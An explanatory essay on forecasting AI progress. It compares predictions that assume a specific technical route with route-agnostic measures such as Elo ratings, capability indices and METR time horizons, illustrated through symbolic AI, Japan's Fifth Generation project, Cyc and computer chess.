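# Forecasting technological progress by one expected route or by measured results

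## Two ways to forecast a technology

Technological forecasting means predicting when a technology will reach a given level of performance or cost. Governments use forecasts to time laws and weapons programmes, companies to time investments, and researchers to choose what to work on. Forecasters can look at two kinds of evidence. One is progress along a particular technical route to a capability, such as simulating a scanned brain or training ever larger language models. The other is what existing systems can do, however they work.

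A *route-specific milestone* is a sign of progress that matters only if the assumed route is the one that succeeds. A *route-agnostic measure* tracks what systems can do, or at what cost, regardless of how they work. Suppose a host expects a friend on the 6:10 train. The arrivals board at the station is a route-specific milestone because it is useful only if she takes the train. Her distance from the house, which her phone shares, is a route-agnostic measure because it shrinks however she travels. However, the board gives an arrival time even before she leaves home, when her distance has not yet changed.

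### The arithmetic of a route forecast

Most forecasts by route rest on one inequality. The capability arrives in the first year in which

available input × efficiency of its use ≥ amount required

The three terms do not have the same standing.

| Term | Example from AI | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Available input | Computing power that a large project can afford | Records of chips and budgets, then a trend line |
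| Efficiency of its use | Gain from better algorithms since a base year | Comparisons of old and new methods, then a trend line |
| Amount required | Computing power sufficient for human-level AI | A judgement, since no such system exists yet |

A forecast can look very scientific because it uses a measured trend, yet still depend on a guess about what that trend will lead to. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the example of an expert who expects AI once computers reach a certain power, and who predicts the date using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The claim that this much power will be enough is still the expert's opinion.

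The effect of a wrong guess depends on how fast the left side grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, an error of a factor k in the requirement moves the date by log k / log g years. A thousandfold error therefore moves the date by about 20 years if the left side doubles every two years, and by about five if it grows fourfold every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives fourfold as the low end of the yearly growth since 2010 in the computing power behind leading AI models. A thousandfold error is plausible because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

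For language models, the input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For years nearly all of it went into pretraining, in which the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next fragment of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, and scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict this loss from the model's size, data and training compute. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining and rewards the model for good outcomes, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Effective compute, the left side of the inequality, is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. The right side is unknown because scaling laws predict loss, and there is no formula for how low the loss must be for a given job. The mix of inputs can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities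 Accelerated?* (2026) lists heavier use of RL and more computation during answering among the changes introduced within a few months of each other around 2024.

The inequality also assumes that enough input will produce the technology. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where work and money will reach the goal, from "insight", where somebody needs a new idea. Managers predict grind fairly well, at least on projects they are not running themselves. The timing of insight is much harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unresolved when they wrote, after more than a century of work. Most forecasts from Moore's law assume that AI requires only grind, and Armstrong and colleagues think few make a convincing case for this. They name whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a brain and simulate it, as an exception because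 its steps are well separated and testable, which is a real argument for forecasting by route.

### When several routes could succeed

Even a perfect forecast for one route can understate the chance that a capability arrives by any route. Suppose three independent routes each have a 20% chance of delivering the capability by a given date. The probability that all three fail is 0.8^3 = 0.512, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, or about 49%. A forecaster who correctly estimated the odds for only one route would report 20%.

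Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because routes often share chips, funding and theory, and the problem itself may be harder than everyone supposes. If all three routes always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds falls back to 20%. In an intermediate case, there is a 50% chance that the problem is tractable. If it is, each route has an independent 40% chance of success; if it is not, every route fails. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^3), or about 39%. Correlation can also be negative. If success on one route ends funding for the others, so that no two ever succeed, the chances add up to 60%.

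Correlation also changes what a failure implies about the remaining routes. If one of three independent routes has failed permanently, there is still a 36% chance that at least one of the other two will succeed. In the example where the problem has an even chance of being tractable, the failure is also evidence that the problem is intractable, so the chance drops to 24%. Forecasters usually have to judge how closely real routes are correlated. Sarma and colleagues point out that brain emulation and deep learning have different bottlenecks, so stagnation in one need not mean stagnation in the other.

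Additional routes to a technology can only raise the chance that it arrives by a given date. A forecaster who judges one route correctly and ignores the others will therefore predict too late a date. Forecasts that were too early, which have been common in AI, need another explanation. Either the forecaster underestimated what was required, or the route could not reach the goal at all.

### How to measure results

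The oldest of the measures that matter here comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76. After the game, each rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 20, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 gains about 15 points. Neither formula has a term for how a player finds a move, so a grandmaster and a program can share one scale if they play each other or common opponents. But the scale has no natural zero, and a rating means little outside the pool of players that produced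 it.

Chatbot leaderboards use the same idea, but a person's vote between two answers replaces the game. What voters like then becomes the target for optimisation. Sarma and colleagues recount that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the LM Arena leaderboard was specially tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the model Meta released.

A capability index puts a test where Elo had an opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. It borrows from item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

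score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve as Elo's, in different units. In the published fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 3, the formula would predict scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

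Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty zero and slope one. The method can compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025 even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the index can later be compared with either.

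The drawback is that one number represents everything a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The number is also hard to interpret, since a capability of 2.65 has no meaning outside the fit.

The time horizon answers that complaint by using human time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the fit:

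chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with a 50% horizon of an hour and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

The data come from about 230 tasks, mostly in software. Engineers are timed as they attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks had no valid timing and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each model then tries each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

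The result is easy to understand but rather fragile. METR ran the fit again on altered data in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. That is strictly better than its real record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit odd failures on easy tasks. Dropping the public tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours. The choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and often leaves the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The set also has too few long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with it.

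The time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In some fields, the link between human time and difficulty may be too weak to use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models.

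The two measures agree fairly well, which is somewhat reassuring. Ho and colleagues found that their index accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But both measures may miss the same things. Epoch AI found a recent speed-up in both and in a mathematics index, but none in a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The three that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and RL therefore works well. So a measure that assumes nothing about how a system works can still be biased towards the abilities its tasks reward.

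Tests also become less useful over time. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was meant to stay hard, but GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, after which the test could no longer be used to distinguish the best models. Sarma and colleagues add that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. A test can also be too hard to show progress. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was a much better model. Similarly, a technology that does nothing useful until its last part is in place will show no measurable results for decades, and progress along the expected route is the only evidence available in the meantime.

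### What studies of past AI forecasts found

Armstrong and colleagues used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compiled by searching the online literature. It held 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong's team converted each timeline into a single median date for human-level AI and compared the dates.

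The predictions did not converge. Excluding dates beyond 2100, they had a standard deviation of 26 years. Experts did no better than non-experts. Their dates had a spread of 26 years, compared with 27 for non-experts, and forecasts that had already failed looked just like those still open. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. It seems unlikely that forecasters who were really tracking milestones would have kept putting AI the same number of years away for six decades. However, people who publish a date for AI may not be typical of their field, and the sample compares experts with non-experts, so it does not test forecasts by route against forecasts from results.

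The same paper examines five famous predictions in detail, which complicate the picture. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, were the best experts available and had a careful plan, but they badly underestimated how hard the work would be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, was right in 1965 that the optimism would fade, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in computing to make predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers judged 172 of his statements and rated 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for claims that specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues advise trusting Kurzweil's model more than his judgement, and more generally preferring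 explicit models to expert intuition.

The 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues covers the newer methods as applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. The review does not claim to be systematic, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers checked. It credits models based on computing power with making their assumptions explicit, but finds that they assume the link between brain-like computing power and AGI without demonstrating it. Extrapolation from measured trends starts from observed data, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and nobody knows how benchmark scores relate to general intelligence. Neither approach has a track record on AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has yet come true. The review rates trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific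 dates as a weak one. The high rating reflects the signal's consistency and independence, and does not mean that computing power predicts capability.

Two of the results it collects suggest that forecasts have problems other than hype. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answers depended on the wording of the question. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Dropping the assumption about the route therefore does not help much if the target is vague.

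### Four questions for a past forecast

The same four questions can be put to a chess program, a solar panel or a brain scan:

1. Which route did the forecasters assume, and which milestone did they watch?
2. What did the milestone do?
3. What did the target capability do?
4. What would a route-agnostic measure available at the time have said?

The second and third questions need separate answers because a milestone can stall while the capability arrives by another route, or be reached on schedule without producing the capability. The fourth is the easiest to answer unfairly. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people who know how things turned out tend to think it was obvious all along, and they recommend judging a prediction only on what was known when it was made. A forecaster in 1985 can't be faulted for lacking an index that Epoch AI built in 2025. Where a measure did exist, only the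 data available at the time count, even if they showed no change.

Famous failures are also a biased sample. People retell forecasts that went wrong in striking ways, and they tend to exaggerate the story. Sarma and colleagues note, for example, that early hype about AI came mostly from a few prominent people, while others, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were much more cautious. Forecasts by route that came true get less attention. Moore's law is one of the few that became famous, and chip makers helped make it true by planning their research around it. Well-known misses can show how an assumed route misleads a forecaster, but measuring how often that happens would require a sample of forecasts chosen without knowing how they turned out.

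## Symbolic reasoning programs, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

Symbolic reasoning was the first route that most AI researchers expected to work, because they assumed that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by rules. A symbolic reasoning program holds statements in a formal language, such as "all birds have wings" and "Tweety is a bird", and applies rules to derive new statements or choose an action. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, put the assumption in its strongest form. They proposed that a physical system that manipulates symbols in this way has everything it needs for general intelligence, and that anything generally intelligent must be such a system. If they were right, progress would come from better rules, more facts and faster inference, and a forecaster could measure it by counting the facts and timing the inferences.

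### Why the early programs were convincing

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw developed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from its goal. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the goal by replacing variables with other expressions. If it found none, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the goal, and tried to prove A.

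One of its shortest proofs needed only the first method. The goal was

(p → ¬p) → ¬p

which means that a statement that implies its own negation is false. One of the axioms is (p ∨ p) → p, where ∨ means "or". Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. Since *Principia* defines A → B as ¬A ∨ B, the part in brackets is another way to write p → ¬p, and the axiom has become the goal.

The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter without its programmers specifying the steps. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, applied similar methods to puzzles. Pamela McCorduck recalls in *Allen Newell*, a chapter of her memoir *This Could Be Important*, that the two programs seemed to confirm a belief as old as Aristotle, that reasoning is the glory of human intelligence. Other human abilities therefore looked easy to reproduce, since a machine could already do what seemed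 hardest.

Symbolic reasoning programs struggled with the number of possible steps. If ten rules apply at every point, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, and a computer that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. If good rules of thumb cut the ten options to two, the same increase in speed adds about ten steps. But rules of thumb that suit propositional logic may be useless elsewhere, so success on one set of problems was weak evidence of success on another.

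### Four predictions for 1967 and one for 1985

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) announced that "machines that think, that learn and that create" already existed. They based four predictions for the next ten years on these results and on the speed of research. Simon had presented the predictions at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

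| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A symbolic program proved a well-known conjecture in 1996; language models settled famous problems in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed date; a program passed for Bach with an audience in 1997 |
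| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Not fulfilled |
| Machines will be able to do any human work | 1985 | Not fulfilled by 2026 |

The prediction about psychology followed from the assumed route. If thought is symbol manipulation, a program that solves problems as people do is a theory of how they think. Simon gave such programs the same standing as the differential equations of physics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. Computer models became common in research on memory and problem solving, but most psychological theories still consist of verbal claims and statistical relationships.

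Simon's prediction about music is harder to judge. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used a computer at the University of Illinois to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, before he made it. David Cope's later program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, recombined fragments of a composer's works. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience thought the program's imitation of Bach was by Bach and a professor's imitation was by the computer. This does not settle the matter, because the listeners were not a panel of critics and the program took its style from Bach.

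The mathematician Richard Bellman was one of the critics in 1958. In a letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, he offered would-be prophets a sardonic "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions."

### When a computer proved an important theorem

Whether Simon and Newell's prediction came true on time depends on what counts as an "important" theorem. A program can endlessly produce true theorems by applying rules to axioms, but Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that the question is which of them mathematicians will find interesting. On a very lenient reading, Simon and Newell were on time. In 1966 a program called SAM V, working interactively with a mathematician, proved a lemma that answered an open question in lattice theory, though few people outside that field would call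 the lemma important.

Symbolic programs later solved problems with less help. Some of the best examples concern quasigroups, which are in effect square tables where every symbol appears once in each row and column. It is often unknown whether a table of a given size can also satisfy some extra equation, and a program can settle the question by cleverly searching all the possibilities. Walsh's *quasigroup existence* lists many such questions that several programs answered.

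The strongest case for the symbolic route came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of computing. The conjecture holds that a particular set of three equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". It had been open since the 1930s, when the mathematician Herbert Robbins proposed it. The route that Simon and Newell expected did produce a notable theorem, 29 years late, but EQP only had to prove a result that Robbins had already proposed.

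Language models removed any remaining doubt in 2026 by settling famous open problems, some of which mathematicians had worked on for decades. They gained this ability through training on text and reinforcement learning, which was not what Simon and Newell had in mind. Symbolic software did check many of the proofs.

### Japan's target of 100 million inferences a second

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, which put the symbolic route on an engineering schedule. The work was done at a new institute, ICOT, by about 40 researchers on loan from industry. They chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. A rule in Prolog, the language they started with, might state that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To check whether Ann is Carl's grandparent, the computer matches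 the question to the rule and then looks for a Y who is Ann's child and Carl's parent. Each such step is roughly one logical inference, and the project rated its machines by how many they could perform per second, a unit called LIPS.

Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, gives the goal as a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. Gaines, writing while the project was under way, set out the institute's targets for applications in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. A translation system was to handle 100,000 words with 90% accuracy, leave the other 10% to human translators, and cost at most 30% as much as human translation. Other systems were to recognise 10,000 spoken words and play Go at a good amateur level. Gaines thought the translation target "not too demanding", at least for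 technical material.

The Fifth Generation project's machines reached roughly the planned speed. According to *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), the journal of the Japanese computing centre JIPDEC, the first machine ran at about 35,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS) and its successor at 330,000. Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe, American computer scientists who reviewed the project in 1993, put the final speed at 150 million LIPS. The project cost about 54 billion yen over 11 years, which Ishikawa (1993) converts to $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

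The unit had changed along the way, however. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund, an outside evaluator, called the machines brilliant but wrote that their LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS". One likely reason is that the researchers had replaced Prolog with their own language, KL1, which suited parallel machines better. When several rules match a question, Prolog tries one and goes back to the others if it fails. KL1 commits to a single rule, so programmers had to write the search themselves. JIPDEC also warned that practical programs might run at speeds much lower than the peak figure.

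The machines' results were less impressive. ICOT demonstrated programs for legal reasoning, protein comparison and circuit layout. The layout program ran 16 times faster on 64 processors than on one, which made it only about as fast as a high-end general-purpose computer. This route-agnostic comparison was a bad sign for special hardware. The project did better in mathematics. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, describes an open problem that the project's theorem prover solved in three hours on 256 processors, when one processor would have taken a month. Yet some of the other programs on Walsh's list solved the same kind of problem on ordinary computers.

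Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that none of the project's applications had gone beyond demonstration, and that the manufacturers had lost interest. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report from June 1992 that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry was offering to give the software away. The newspaper blamed the project's commercial failure on a shift in the computer industry since 1982, and credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Commercial failure alone would not refute the symbolic route, but a larger problem is that nobody had shown how many logical inferences per second (LIPS) translation or speech recognition would require, or that a shortage of LIPS was holding them back.

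### Cyc and the count of assertions

American companies responded to the Japanese project by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, where Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. Lenat's earlier programs had made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, but the discoveries stopped once the programs had exhausted their initial rules. Lenat concluded that the programs lacked common sense and that people would have to type it in. For example, Cyc needed to know that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table, and that nobody can remember an event that has not happened yet (Lenat 1995).

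In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. The plan allowed about a decade for entering knowledge by hand. From the mid-1990s Cyc was to learn mainly by reading, and eventually by running its own experiments.

Lenat's estimate of the labour was remarkably accurate. Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the total at 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million rules. The number of rules is about a hundred times what Lenat had thought sufficient, although the later counts include simple assertions as well as rules. Cyc still did not start learning on its own from ordinary text on the scale that Lenat had forecast. The milestone kept moving because only such learning could show how many assertions were enough.

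Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It inferred that two people knew each other because an organisation chart showed they had once sat next to each other. Staff still interviewed experts and entered their knowledge for each new job.

Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and complains that the company behind it was secretive. That secrecy makes it hard to tell how well or badly Cyc worked, and it left outsiders with little but the number of assertions to judge its progress by.

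### What tests of speech, translation and vision showed

Speech recognition had the clearest tests. In 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA asked for systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% error. Gaines reports that its contractors comfortably achieved this by 1976. They could use any method, and the most successful system, Harpy, searched a network of permitted sentences and did little that resembled reasoning. IBM's researchers, who estimated the probabilities of sounds and words from recordings, reported accuracies between 67% and 99% for single speakers. Statistical methods like theirs dominated the field by the end of the 1980s.

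Translation research followed the same course a little later. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, ICOT's director, Fuchi (1987), called logic programming "extremely well suited" to natural language. Within about a year, IBM researchers proposed translating by statistics, using the Canadian parliament's bilingual records. In 1992 and 1993, ARPA compared their system with Systran, an established program with hand-written rules. The statistical system produced more fluent English, but Systran conveyed more of the meaning. Human translators were clearly better than both.

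Burck gave an early warning about computer vision in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964), which cited work at MIT on how people continually pick out relevant patterns from a mass of data and described the remaining job as colossal. Gaines doubted that the Fifth Generation would include general computer vision at all. In 1989 a team at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples, to read handwritten digits from US postcodes without anyone writing rules for the digits' shapes. It misread about 5% of the digits in a test set.

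A forecaster who followed these error rates could have seen by about 1990 that programs that learned from data were matching or beating hand-written rules on some narrow tasks. The forecaster could not have predicted from the rates when a machine would hold a conversation, or that neural networks would be the method. In 1982 the rates gave little reason to expect learning to succeed. Gaines describes why AI researchers had turned away from it in the 1960s. The learning machines of the time had not worked, and researchers reasoned that if they could not program a computer to do a task, they probably could not program it to learn the task either. This reasoning proved wrong. It also made learning easy to overlook as a competing route, because researchers tended to put off tasks that nobody could write rules for.

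### Dreyfus's critique and the replies

Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against the symbolic route in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). On forecasting, he argued that early success on simple problems was no evidence of progress towards general intelligence, just as climbing a tree is not progress towards the moon. The record of the 1958 predictions supports his argument.

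Dreyfus's deeper argument was that applying a rule depends on context. A rule such as "if a guest is cold, close the window" fails when the room is full of smoke. The programmer can add a rule for smoke, but that rule will have exceptions too, and recognising them requires a sense of what matters in the situation. Dreyfus held that people get this sense from their bodies, skills and habits, which they cannot write down as a list of facts. If he was right, adding facts may even make the problem worse, because the program has more of them to sort through.

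Defenders of symbolic AI answered that the regress has to stop somewhere, and in a computer it stops at rules that the machine simply executes. Seymour Papert of MIT also accused Dreyfus of treating the limits of existing programs as limits on what any program could do. Gaines considered the 1972 book balanced but out of date, because researchers had given up on general problem solvers and turned to expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge. MYCIN, with about 400 rules, could diagnose infections about as well as leading doctors, and a system with some 2,500 rules configured computers for customers. Both succeeded, but in fields where experts could state most of the relevant rules. Cyc tested whether the method would extend to everyday knowledge, and its results favour Dreyfus.

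Language models are evidence against both Dreyfus's view and the symbolic programme that Newell, Simon and Lenat pursued. They run on digital computers, which execute exact rules, and they handle much of the context that Dreyfus thought such machines would miss. But those rules are arithmetic on billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no programmer wrote them as statements about things like guests and windows.

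The more modest claim that symbolic programs are useful for checking reasoning has held up better. A proof checker such as Lean is a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. It verifies steps reliably but is not especially good at choosing them, which was also the Logic Theorist's difficulty. A language model often suggests good steps but can make convincing errors. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined the two approaches. Its neural network proposed steps, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the successful proofs became training data. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

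This shows that symbolic rules are useful to a system that learns, but not that they are sufficient for intelligence. Combining the two works best where a formal language can express the whole problem. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

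## Computer chess and Go

Chess and Go have scales of playing strength that apply to both people and programs, so they allow a direct comparison between forecasts based on an expected route and forecasts based on measured results. Chess players have Elo ratings. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap between the players.

### From imitating masters to searching faster

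Many early researchers expected that a program would have to reason about chess as masters do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters look at fewer moves than weaker players but follow them further. L. Stephen Coles recounts in Dr. Dobb's *Computer Chess* (1994) that the former world champion Max Euwe could look at a complex position for five to ten seconds and then rebuild it without a mistake. Strong players did no better than weak ones when the pieces were on random squares, which suggested that strong players relied on familiar patterns. In the late 1950s Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote a program meant to imitate grandmasters, but it needed more than an hour per move.

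Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, call this the "emulation" camp. They belonged to the rival "engineering" camp, which held that what works for people may not suit computers. They had built Deep Thought as students, and three of them had moved to IBM to build its successor, Deep Blue.

The engineers' programs worked by search. A program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on for a fixed number of plies (moves by one side). A scoring function then rates the final positions by counting pieces and features such as control of the centre, and the program works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each ply would multiply the work by 38. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six. For example, if one reply to a move wins the program's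 queen, the program can reject that move without examining the other replies.

Programmers found in the 1970s that each additional ply of search added about 200 rating points. Many AI researchers resisted the idea that deeper search can make up for missing knowledge. In the collection *Computer Chess History* (1990), Tony Marsland cites a 1980 playoff as perhaps the best evidence that it can. Ken Thompson's machine Belle, which searched deeply but had little chess knowledge built in, convincingly beat a program called Chaos.

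### What the ratings predicted

The first and last ratings below come from Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, and the others from Hsu and colleagues.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Early programs | 800 |
| 1966 | MacHack | 1500 |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Over 2700 |

A forecaster in 1985 could have drawn a line through the computer ratings of 1500 in 1966 and 2200 in 1983, which rises by about 41 points a year. Coles's line for the best human players rises by only two points a year and is at about 2790 in 1983. The gap of 590 points was therefore closing by 39 points a year, so the lines would meet after about 15 years, in 1998. With the faster growth between 1979 and 1983, they would meet in 1995. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997.

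The date when computers overtook the best human chess players depends on which machines count. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, and a win over six games is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list to follow programs on ordinary home computers. The top program rating was 1631 in 1984 and passed that of the top humans only by about 2005. Progress was also smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of normal progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

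Chess computers' Elo ratings rose in a straight line while computers were getting exponentially faster. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) treats this as evidence that exponential inputs can produce slower growth in performance. Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. The Elo formula partly supports this, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. The line predicts the same year for Deep Blue's win under either reading.

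### Levy's bet and other dated forecasts

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him within ten years. Several other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy thought no program was good enough for a formal match until 1977, and he won the bet by beating CHESS 4.7 in Toronto in 1978. Coles gives Levy's rating as 2440, which under the Elo formula means an expected score of about 93% per game against a program rated 2000.

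Ratings would not have helped much in 1968. A line through 800 in 1956 and 1500 in 1966 reaches 2340 by 1978, only 100 points below Levy's rating, so it would have made the bet look fairly close. But the slope depended on only two ratings, one of them an estimate for programs that could barely play, so it was little better than a guess.

By the mid-1980s, more data were available. Levy took the ratings from 1967 to 1985 and projected from them that a program would reach world-champion level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess programmers and players, reports this extrapolation and a poll of 43 experts at the 1989 computer championship. The median answer was about 2000, and one participant answered "never". Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than his extrapolation. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989.

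| Made in | Forecaster | Basis | Date predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Levy | Past ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Levy | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1989 | Experts in the poll | Judgement | 2005 (mean, excluding "never") | 8 years late |
| 1990 | Deep Thought's designers | Speed of their next machine | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | Judgement | 2010–2020 | At least 13 years late |
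| 1994 | Coles | Past ratings | 1997 | None |

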